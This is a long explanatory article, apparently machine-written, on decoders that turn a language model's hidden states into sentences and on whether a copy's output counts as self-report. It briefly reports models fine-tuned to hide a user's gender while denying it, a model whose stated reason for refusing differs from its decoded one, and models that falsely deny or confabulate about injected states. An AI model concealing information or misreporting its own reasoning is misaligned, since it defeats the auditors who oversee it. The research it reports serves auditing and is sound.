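# When a language model's hidden states are read by a copy of itself: external reading or self-report?

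## Four ways to get a sentence about a hidden state

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In between, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, which often carry information that never appears in the reply. Since about 2024, researchers have been turning hidden states into ordinary sentences by feeding them to a second language model, usually a copy of the first. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Much of the interest in it comes from auditing, where someone wants to know what a model has inferred about a user, or what its makers trained it to conceal, and can't tell from its replies.

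When a copy of a model produces a sentence about that model's hidden state, the sentence is hard to classify as external reading or self-report. It resembles both a blood test and a patient's own account, two sources of information that a doctor can easily tell apart.

### Weights, runs and activations

Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, typically billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. A run is one pass of the model over one context, such as a conversation so far. The model computes its activations during each run from the weights and the text, so two runs with the same weights can have no activations in common.

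Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model holds one vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the sequence of vectors running up through the layers as the residual stream, a view they take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vectors after layer ℓ are

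$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately. By the middle layers, the vector at the last word of a sentence can hold material that attention has gathered from the whole sentence, along with associations that nobody wrote down. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so text that someone adds at the end leaves the earlier activations exactly as they were.

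Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. It can alter all the weights, but a cheaper and very common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes them and trains a small add-on, an adapter. Where the original model multiplies a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one computes $Wx + sBAx$, with $s$ a fixed scaling factor and $A$ and $B$ two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, nearly 17 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, less than one per cent. Take the adapter off and the original model is back, unchanged. (The change in behaviour while it is on can still be large.)

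### A belief that nobody stated

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025), a study from the research lab Transluce, gives an example that we will use throughout. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. When asked for "the capital", it answers Paris. The model is treating the user as French, though the user never claimed to be. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing instead, the replies would have drawn on a Japanese context.

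"Belief" here means little more than that pattern. To measure it, Choi and colleagues append questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and have another language model judge what each reply presupposes. They call the result the revealed belief, which can differ from the truth. If the user is a tourist from Ohio, "the user is French" is false, but "the model takes the user to be French" may still be correct, because only the second statement is about a hidden state.

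A decoder is a language model that takes activations from a target model, the model under study, and produces text about them. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants also filled in a demographic survey, one decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the target model's revealed belief about their gender 73% of the time. Scoring the decoder only against the survey would mark it wrong when it had correctly read the target model's mistaken belief.

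### The four arrangements

Suppose the target model has processed the message "We took the kids up the Eiffel Tower on Sunday", and a researcher wants a sentence about what nationality the model assumes the writer has. The researcher can get one in four ways, which differ in how much of the model they use and how much of its computation on this message.

| Source of the sentence | Weights in common with the target | What it gets from the target's run | Output |
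|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | Activations from fixed positions | Scores for a preset list of labels |
| Unmodified copy | All | Usually one activation | Free text |
| Fine-tuned copy | The original weights, with further training on top | One activation or many | Free text |
| The model itself, in conversation | All | The whole run so far, including the words | Free text |

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. Researchers collect many conversations with known labels, record the target's activation $h$ for each, and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ gives the highest score to the right label. Choi and colleagues fitted theirs to the middle layer, at the last five tokens before the reply, because those tokens are the same in every conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of stereotypes and implicit personalization, used a separate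 probe for every model, layer and demographic attribute, with an extra class for "no information". Such a simple tool has a chance of working because inferences about the user correspond to linear directions in the residual stream, as Chen, Wu and colleagues report for several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?* The probe outputs only a score for a label such as "French", and the researcher writes the sentence about the hidden state.

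A reading taken from outside the model can still be wrong. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked a set of probes from 2024 that recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Simple classifiers that used no language model, only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, scored 0.92 to 0.98. The published accuracies therefore don't establish whether the model represents its users at all. The Eiffel Tower example has the same weakness, because a program that counted the words in the message could also output "French". This doubt applies equally to the probe and the other three arrangements.

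Using an unmodified copy requires no training. The researcher runs the same model a second time on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the activation at X with the one from the Eiffel Tower run, and lets the computation continue. This is self-patching, and the best-known framework for it is *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). "Copy" is slightly misleading, since the same weights on the same machine can serve both runs. The runs differ in context, because the second receives only the vector and not the text about the family outing. The second run still has everything the model learned in training, however, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the computation after the patch can add information that the vector did not contain. If the continuation mentions France, the vector may have encoded France, or it may have encoded only a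 famous tower and the model supplied the rest.

A fine-tuned copy has had practice at the task. Choi and colleagues start from the target's own weights and add a LoRA adapter of rank 16. The decoder's prompt begins with a row of question marks, whose activations the researchers replace with the target's, and continues with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training pushes the decoder towards answers that fit the target's revealed belief. Other designs vary this:

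- Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train decoders on a wider mixture of tasks, so that an auditor can put arbitrary questions to them.
- Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, compress the activations into a short list of concepts before the decoder receives them, which lets a person check what an answer rested on.
- In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one copy describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

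In all of these, the decoder has learned something that the target never did. The target can also have training that the decoder lacks. Karvonen and colleagues train an oracle on the activations of an ordinary chat model, then apply it without further training to versions of that model that have since been trained to keep secrets. The oracle and these targets come from the same model but are no longer duplicates.

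Finally, the researcher can ask the target itself by adding "What nationality do you think I am?" to the conversation. The activations from the Eiffel Tower message don't have to be moved to another run, because attention can draw on them at every layer while the model writes its answer. But the model can also use the words of the message, so it may answer much as any reader would, by noticing the tower and guessing. The answer also depends on what training has taught the model about which remarks are acceptable.

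That last influence can be strong. Choi and colleagues found that direct questions often worked well with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did worse on gender than on other attributes, which they attributed to gender being more controversial to voice. With the 70-billion-parameter version, on the PRISM conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 47% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the correct answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Six per cent is far below chance, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues studied models deliberately fine-tuned to tailor answers to a user of one gender and to deny knowing the gender when asked. Their oracle could recover it from the activations.

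### Where the copies belong

The linear probe gives an external reading, which is a statement about the model produced by a process outside it. The probe has none of the target's weights, and it learned its labels from researchers. The answer in conversation is a self-report, which is a statement about its own state that the model makes in its own run when asked, whether or not the statement is any good. The two copies are harder to classify. An unmodified copy has exactly the weights that would have produced the self-report, but it has seen none of the conversation. Its statement is a self-report if having the same weights is enough, but an external reading if the statement must come from the target's own run. A fine-tuned copy is harder still to classify, because part of its ability comes from training that the target did not have.

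Researchers describe the copies both as external readers and as models reporting on themselves. Choi and colleagues use the language of introspection to explain why they gave their decoder the target's weights. Their reason was an earlier finding that models have privileged access to their own representations, meaning an advantage over outside observers in learning about them. Yet they also describe the decoder as a way of reading the target and compare its accuracy with that of asking the target directly, as though these were separate sources. Barez and colleagues discuss fine-tuned decoders as indirect evidence for the hypothesis that a language model has special access to itself, but elsewhere in the same survey they call such a decoder a separate model.

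An auditor soon has to settle the classification. Suppose the target answers that it took the user to be French, and a decoder given the target's activations also says that the assistant assumes a French user. If the decoder is a measuring instrument, its output is a measurement that supports the target's answer. But the activation may have held little beyond the tower, and the target and its copy may both have supplied "French" from an association they learned in the same training. In that case, the two outputs are not independent evidence.

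Disagreement between the decoder and the target model raises the same problem. Huang and colleagues report that their target model's stated reason for refusing a harmful request is typically the user's safety, whereas their decoder's explanation is legal liability. Some of the concepts active in the decoder's input were related to liability, which is a reason to take its explanation seriously. Without a check of that kind, the auditor would have to decide whether an external reading had contradicted the model's self-report or whether one model had given two conflicting self-reports.

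Auditing is already a standard use for these tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the method can reveal that a hint misled a model, or that a model made something up without saying so. In both cases, the model's own account is in doubt. An auditor who then writes that two methods confirmed a finding is assuming that the decoder could have been right where the model was wrong.

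## Tests for calling a statement a self-report

If the model in the Eiffel Tower conversation answers "I assumed you were French", the sentence is plainly about the model. It is less clear whether it has anything to do with the model's hidden states, because a model can talk fluently about itself, as it can about anything else. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed conditions for taking such talk seriously. Most write about introspection, roughly a self-report that draws on the state it describes, and most assume that the speaker is the model under study. When the speaker is a copy, that assumption is the point in dispute.

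### Reports that the state has caused

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the least demanding test. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it describes an internal state accurately and a causal process connects the state to the report. Their example of a failure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they asked for a few lines about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Its training data contains many human writers' accounts of their work, and imitation of these explains the list better than any link to the states behind the poem.

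Their example of success uses a setting called the sampling temperature. After its last layer, the model has a score $z_i$ for each token that could come next, and the software picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins, while a high $T$ gives unlikely tokens a real chance. Whoever calls the model sets $T$, and nothing tells the model its value. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence shaped the answer, which is all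 the causation that the definition requires. (They offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how often the model gets it right.)

A linear probe is more certain to meet the causal condition than Gemini is. It computes its score for "French" by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so the state causes the reading by construction. The definition excludes the probe only because the probe isn't the language model. The model's answer in conversation may fail the causal condition. If the answer is only a guess from the tower, then the message caused both the belief and the answer, and the belief did not affect the answer.

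### Reports that nobody else could make as cheaply

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to this definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature. When the subject wakes, the experimenter shows them the thermometer, and they correctly report a fever. The fever caused the report, but the subject only read an instrument that anyone in the room could have read. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

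They tested the elephant example on four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then judged its own temperature. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence. Each model wrote 567 sentences, with three runs of every combination at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported "high" more often for the fictional animals than for elephants.

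In a second study, Song and colleagues tested directly for privileged access. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared how well three judges could tell whether the temperature had been low or high: the model that had just written the sentence, the same model given the sentence and the request in a fresh prompt, and a different model given the same material. The model that had just written the sentence did no better than the other judges, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

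This result is evidence against the claim that a model can report its temperature in this way. It is weaker evidence about privileged access, because no judge can show an advantage on a task that none of them can do. Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access, because the software applies $T$ after the network computes its scores, so the setting reaches the model only through the words the software picks. By contrast, an inference about a user's nationality can be present in the activations, where the model could in principle use it without rereading anything.

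If probes are allowed, the definition's clause about computation means that the model's answer in that case stops being introspection wherever a probe is equally reliable. A linear probe for fifty nationalities multiplies the 4,096 entries of an activation by fifty columns of weights, which takes about 205,000 multiplications, while Llama-3.1-8B does roughly eight billion for every token it writes. The third party also needs the activation and a trained probe, and the definition leaves open whose total includes the computation for either. The clause is awkward because the verdict could change when someone trains a better probe, even if the model stays the same. For an auditor, the more useful comparison is with another model that reads the same conversation. If that model says "French" as often and as correctly, the auditor learns nothing more by asking the target.

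### Reports that start from an inner representation

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A description is grounded if a different state would have produced a different description. When a model calls itself a transformer, the description is accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned the phrase in training. Internality requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through text the model has already written. This rules out the elephant sentences. It would also rule out "I assumed you were French" if the model had inferred its assumption from having quoted the euro exchange rate.

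The remaining condition is metacognitive representation: the model must represent the state as its own before or while it reports it. Lindsey motivates this with a thought experiment in which experimenters stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the inclination supplies the last word. The statement is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not represent its own state until it produced the word.

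"I think you are French" is open to the same doubt, because the question largely dictates the opening words and a leaning towards saying "French" would complete the sentence. Lindsey avoids this problem by asking questions that the state can't answer just by making related words more likely, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought. An inclination to say "love" doesn't by itself produce "yes". An auditor could similarly ask whether the model has assumed anything about the user that the user never stated.

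The probe can meet the conditions of accuracy, grounding and internality, but it fails metacognitive representation because it only translates a state into a label. Metacognitive representation therefore separates self-report from measurement, but it is also the hardest of the four conditions to check. Lindsey tests grounding by planting known concepts in a model's activations, but he acknowledges that his evidence for metacognitive representations is indirect.

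### Reports about the speaker's current state

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, thinks introspection is too hard to check and proposes a narrower target, which he names after proprioception, the human sense of where one's limbs are. He sets four conditions for any study that trains models to report. The first makes the speaker's identity explicit, since the model must report on itself. The state it reports must also be its current one rather than an earlier copy's, internal rather than visible in its text, and natural rather than planted by an experimenter. None of the earlier studies in his comparison fully meets all four conditions.

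His main example is routing in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model might be asked which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer is a number that the model's makers can look up, but it doesn't appear in the text, and no human writer has described such a thing from experience, so the model can't find the answer by imitating human writing.

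Geiping trained several small models to answer such questions, mainly LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts in each of these layers. Training began with fixed question templates, then moved to free conversation, where the model wrote its own replies and answered a question about a token in the exchange. The correct expert always came from the same pass that produced the training signal. To discourage memorising, he kept a table of the most common answer for each token and layer, and gave little weight to examples where the table's answer was correct.

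| Method of naming the top expert | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 3.1% |
| Table of the most common expert for that token and layer | 19.0% |
| Model after training on templates | 71.7% |
| Model after further training in conversation | 70.5% |

On the questions that the table would have got wrong, the model trained in conversation was right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was low on other questions. For example, a model trained on all the routing questions was right only 8.4% of the time when asked what share of the routing weight the leading expert received, compared with 5.6% for the table.

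Geiping insists on current labels because training changes the model's weights, which changes the routing. Suppose a researcher records at the start that "cat" goes to expert 12, and by the thousandth step the model sends it to expert 7. Training on the stored label still rewards the answer "12". No activation in the model now corresponds to that answer, so the model can improve its score only by learning which words and contexts usually went with which label, and inferring the answer from the text. Geiping found that the labels changed considerably during training in most of his tasks, and that where they had changed, his models mostly gave the new answer.

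This is good evidence that the reports follow the present model and not an old one. It is less certain that they depend on the routing itself. The table is a weak comparison because it ignores context, and Song and colleagues would presumably want a comparison with a different model trained on the same questions and reading the same text. They also suggest that their definition could exclude very low-level states such as the value of a single neuron, and an expert's number may be one of those. The best test holds the text fixed while the state varies. Routing allows this because rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. In those cases the trained model named one of the two experts but could only guess which had been chosen. When Geiping forced changes in the routing from outside, however, models trained in conversation stayed significantly above chance,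 except when he swapped the top expert for a random one.

There is no such natural test for the Eiffel Tower belief. With the weights and the text fixed, the activations are fixed too, apart from rounding, so a researcher would have to alter the belief artificially to see whether the answer changed with it. Unlike a probe's reading, the answer in conversation at least comes from the model it describes, in its current state. Geiping adds that a probe, which researchers calibrate from data, is itself an interpretation of the hidden state.

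### Three meanings of "same model"

The requirement that a model report on itself is ambiguous, because "the same model" can mean the same weights, the same run, or the same character in conversation. A copy of the target may be the same model in one sense but not in another. In the second temperature study, for example, the judge had the same weights as the writer but a fresh prompt, and Song and colleagues treated it as a separate condition from the writer.

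Philosophers call this the problem of individuation: if a language model has anything like beliefs, what exactly has them? Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates and add two of their own. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, cites a list of six ways to think of an AI's self: its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with the software around it. These writers are mostly concerned with minds and moral status, but their distinctions can also be used to classify decoders.

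If the weights identify the speaker, an unmodified copy counts as the target and a fine-tuned one, strictly speaking, does not. But it is strange to treat the weights alone as the speaker, because they are the same in every conversation, whether or not the model takes the user to be Japanese. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the thing we talk to, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts.

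If a self-report must come from the same run, both copies are outsiders and only the answer given in the conversation qualifies. But it can be unclear what counts as the same run, because hosting companies often move a conversation between servers. The new server usually rebuilds the activations by passing the transcript through the same weights, which gives almost exactly the same numbers. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this creates a second individual or continues the first. For a researcher who wants a report on the model's belief about the user, the rebuilt run is as useful as the original.

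What a self-patched copy lacks, then, is the rest of the context. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. That comes to about 8.2 million numbers. Self-patching usually hands over a single vector, which in that model has 8,192 entries, a thousandth as many. (The vector may condense a lot of what matters, so this compares sizes and not information.)

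A looser version of this test requires the same conversation rather than the same computation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. Beckmann and Butlin explain that, on this view, a thread can continue even when a different model takes over the transcript. A different model that read the Eiffel Tower exchange and answered the next question would therefore be giving a self-report, while a copy of the target that received only the activation would not. This is an odd result for auditing, where researchers use the first kind of model as an outside comparison.

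Beckmann and Butlin argue that a thread does not survive a change of model, using an example from research on Claude. When the model was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before writing the first word. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have those two words but not the plan, and might well end the line with "habit". If they are right, having the transcript isn't enough to make the second model's account of the plan a self-report.

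The remaining sense is the character, or persona. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that people can re-identify and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite evidence that personas have a basis in the activations. In one study, a direction that tracked how much a model liked a task responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to phishing emails when the model was in its usual assistant role. When the model adopted an "evil" persona, the same direction responded strongly to phishing. The question of what the model prefers may therefore have no answer until someone specifies the character. Beckmann and Butlin consider drawing the boundary either around one character within one conversation or around the same character wherever the same weights produce it. A copy in a separate run could be the same speaker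 only under the wider boundary.

| Sense of "same model" | Unmodified copy | Fine-tuned copy | Model asked in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No, unless the adapter comes off | Yes |
| Same run | No | No | Yes, or a near-exact rebuild |
| Same character | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt and the training | Usually |

Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled which candidate is right, and an auditor doesn't need them to, because each candidate identifies a different influence on what a model or its copy says. The weights supply learned associations, such as the one between the tower and France. The run supplies evidence about this user. The character affects what the speaker is willing to say, which matters for topics like gender, where Choi and colleagues found direct answers much worse than their decoder's. An auditor who suspects that the target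 is withholding something has reason to consult a speaker with a different character, even if its weights are identical. But if the auditor is worried about a false association learned in training, a speaker with the same weights would share it.

### If self-knowledge is interpretation anyway

On the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view, as Geiping summarises it, human introspection is ordinary interpretation turned inward. Carruthers would therefore reject the claim that a real self-report involves no interpretation, which one might use to distinguish it from a decoder's interpretation of the target from outside. Comșa and Shanahan describe a family of similar accounts, on which people understand others through a theory of mind and apply the same theory to their own actual, imagined or expected conduct. For example, a man who finds that he has checked the door three times concludes that he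 is anxious, much as his wife would.

If people know themselves by interpretation, interpreting a state can't disqualify a copy's statement from being a self-report. The copy may even have more evidence in one respect, since it receives part of the target's internal state, while the human interpreter in these accounts relies largely on conduct. But this view doesn't establish that the copy and its target are the same speaker. The man and his wife both interpret, but only his conclusion is self-knowledge, because he is drawing it about himself. Whether the copy is in the man's position or his wife's still depends on whether the speaker is taken to be the weights, the run or the character.

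Carruthers's view would also make it matter less whether a statement counts as a self-report. People value self-reports partly because they think the speaker has a source of information that nobody else has. If speakers only interpret themselves, an accurate outsider with the same evidence deserves as much belief. A decoder made from a different model would be doing the same kind of thing as a copy, and an auditor would have to compare their records of accuracy. This fits the lenient definition of Comșa and Shanahan, who say that theirs matches accounts of this kind, but it fits badly with Song and colleagues, whose definition centers on access that others lack.

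### What authors call their decoders

Geiping classes both self-patching and activation oracles as external decoders. He considers them valuable but describes them as separate from the main model, which has no access to their outputs. Pasting the decoder's sentence into the conversation would give the model access, but the model would then be like the subject with the thermometer. It would be using a tool to look up its own internal workings, which Geiping distinguishes from proprioception.

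Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call a closely related arrangement self-explaining. They fine-tune a copy of a target model to describe the target's internal features and to predict what happens when someone alters its activations or input. They frame their main hypothesis in terms of privileged access, and report that copies generally explain a target better than different models do. In a footnote, they concede that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the target stays fixed while training changes the explainer. They use the term more loosely because they think it's more useful to explain existing models than to insist on the strict sense. Geiping doesn't describe their explainer as reporting on itself, and places part of their work midway between self-report and external decoding.

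Calling the output a self-report rather than an external reading can affect how much people trust it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that rebuilding an activation from a description identifies the activation without explaining it. They worry that a regulator will take such descriptions as testimony.

The difference in labels reflects a practical difficulty, which is that training a model to report on itself better also changes the model. Geiping lets the target change along with the reporter, so that they remain one model, and he welcomes the possibility that the routing may shift in ways that make it easier to report. His trained model can describe its own routing, but that routing is not quite the same as the original model's. Li and colleagues keep the original model as the target and accept that the trained reporter differs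 from it. Their approach is the natural choice for an audit, because an audit concerns the model that people are already using.

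## How an unmodified copy reads an injected state

The best-known forms of self-patching date from 2024, when Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes and Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao published a closely related method, SelfIE. Most decoders that researchers have since built for auditing, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, are fine-tuned copies. A copy without fine-tuning still shows most clearly what a copy contributes, because any skill it has comes from the target's own weights.

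### The operation, step by step

The model $\mathcal{M}$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the researcher records the activation $h_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The researcher then chooses a second prompt $T$, called the target prompt, along with a position $i^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$ in it. A model $\mathcal{M}^*$ processes $T$ as far as layer $\ell^*$, where the researcher makes the replacement

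$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell).$$

The bar marks an activation in the second run. The remaining layers then run as usual and the model writes a continuation. The mapping function $f$ translates between models whose vectors differ in length or meaning. When both runs use the same model, $f$ can be the identity, $f(h) = h$, and the vector goes across untouched. (In Patchscopes, "target" refers to the run that receives the vector, not to the model under study.)

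In one example, the researchers run Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, on the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the activation at the last token of the name. They then run the model on a target prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description ("Syria: Country in the Middle East"), and ends with the letter x. They replace the activation at x with the saved one, using the same layer in both runs, and the model continues the pattern by describing x.

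| Layer | What the model writes about x |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | Diana's name and dates, her marriage to Prince Charles, her beauty and humanitarian work |

The target prompt has the same wording in every row, so the changes must come from the vector and the layer. The changes fit what attention does in the source run. In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" holds little information beyond Wales itself, and by the sixth, attention has added information from the rest of the name. But as in the Eiffel Tower example, the vector may only identify Diana, and the remaining layers may supply 1961, 1997 and the marriage.

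SelfIE differs mainly in the prompt. As Lindsey describes it, the researcher inserts the activation into blank positions before a phrase such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message". The model then continues as though the vector were a message someone had sent.

### What the copy lacks

The vector arrives without the rest of its context. In the original run, the layers above $\ell$ keep combining the vector at "Wales" with the vectors before it. In the second run, they can attend only to Syria, DiCaprio, Samsung and the punctuation between them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nothing more from the source can leak into the description.

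The copy also lacks the results of the original run's later layers, but it processes the injected vector through later layers of its own. Suppose the model reading about the Eiffel Tower infers that the user is French only at layer 18, and a researcher patches the vector from layer 12 into the copy. The copy may draw the same inference from the tower in its own layers 13 to 18. Its output, "French", would then match the target model's eventual inference but misdescribe what layer 12 represented. The copy can also miss an inference that the target model makes. If that inference depends on an earlier message that attention brings in only at layer 18, the copy never receives the information it needs.

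### Vectors in unfamiliar places

During training, the layers below always computed the vector at x from the text that ended in x. Self-patching replaces it with a vector from a different text, and sometimes from a different depth. The receiving layer may therefore get an input unlike any it processed in training (an out-of-distribution input), and the model may then produce a sensible description, an unrelated one or nonsense.

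The evidence for this problem is mostly indirect. Readings get worse where we would expect a large mismatch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pairing of source and target layer, and found that extracting facts worked best when both were in the early to middle part of the model. They suggest that vectors from late layers have already shifted towards predicting the next word, which makes other information harder to reach.

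Patching into late target layers causes a different problem. The patch replaces the activation at x in only one layer, so the words generated afterwards can still attend to the original activations at x in the layers below. With the source prompt "Paris Hilton", Vicuna first described rigatoni, then Hilton Hotels, and by layer 6 the socialite. From layer 7 it began to write that x was a placeholder or a variable, which correctly describes the letter x.

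The length of the injected vector also affects the reading. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) tried to read the output of an MLP by itself, before the model adds it to the residual stream. For the word "Wales" in a late layer, self-patching gave "Tesla, Car Company". When they multiplied the same vector by a constant $\alpha$ before patching it, they got "Royalty Title of a Woman". They attribute the difference to features in the original vector being too weak for the model to interpret. This is plausible given how transformers rescale vectors. Most current models normalise a vector's length before each layer reads it, so multiplying it by $\alpha$ hardly changes what the next layer reads. It does change how large the vector is relative to what that layer adds to it, and such additions quickly outweigh a short vector.

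The researcher chooses the layers, the scale $\alpha$ and the prompt, and each choice can change the sentence the copy produces. An auditor who didn't already know that "Wales" was part of a princess's title would have had trouble telling which value of $\alpha$ gave the right reading. *Superscopes* includes a procedure that chooses $\alpha$ automatically, based on the similarity between vectors, but Jacobi and Niv warn that too large a value distorts the result.

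The same difficulty affects the main comparison between Patchscopes and linear probes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested twelve kinds of fact on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The largest city in x". Patching did significantly better than a probe on six of the twelve. For the currencies of countries, it scored 51.0% against 17.7%. However, they counted a patched answer as correct if any target layer produced the right word within twenty tokens, whereas the probe had to rank the right answer first. They also kept only facts that the model could already state when asked in words. This is good evidence that the vectors contain enough to recover the facts. It is weaker evidence about how often an auditor would be right, because the auditor has to pick a target layer without knowing the answer. (Not every choice is so delicate. In a different task, predicting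 the model's next token, several random sets of examples in the target prompt gave similar results.)

### Adding a vector to the model's own run

Concept injection, the method behind Lindsey's study, is almost the same operation. For each of fifty words, he recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average over other words. The difference, $v_c$, stands for the concept $c$. In a new run he then made the change

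$$h_i^\ell \leftarrow h_i^\ell + \alpha v_c$$

at every position from just before the question to the end of the answer. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Another language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Injections at that strength also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no".

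Most trials still failed. With the vector for "ocean", the model once wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The denial was false, since the vector had plainly affected the answer. The explanation in the prompt also mattered greatly. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

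| | Self-patching | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the activation | Replaces it, usually at one position | Adds to it at many positions |
| Origin of the vector | The text under study | Prompts that name a chosen word |
| Typical request | Describe x | Do you detect an injected thought? |
| What the answer is meant to reveal | What the earlier run represented | Whether someone altered this run, and how |

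The difference between replacing and adding can't explain why one procedure counts as interpretability and the other as introspection. A researcher could patch Diana's vector into a prompt that asks about injected thoughts, and the result would look like Lindsey's experiment. Lindsey also injected a concept and asked the model, "What are you thinking about?" He regards success on that question as less impressive than detecting an injected thought because an inclination to say the word is enough, as in his "love" example. The model is then doing much what Vicuna did with Diana's vector, turning an unexplained activation into words.

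It also matters which run the answer is about. Researchers use a self-patched copy's output to draw conclusions about an earlier run on a different text. In concept injection, the altered run itself produces the answer, so the answer can at least be about that run's current state.

Self-patching is the more natural of the two methods. The model formed its representation of Diana by itself, and only the place where the researchers put it is artificial. Lindsey injected "ocean" himself, which is how he knows the right answer, but this leaves open how well the result carries over to states that arise in ordinary use.

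Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary use. He wrote an arbitrary word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If he had added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had intended the word, sometimes with an invented reason. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to answer, although nobody had mentioned injections.

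### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

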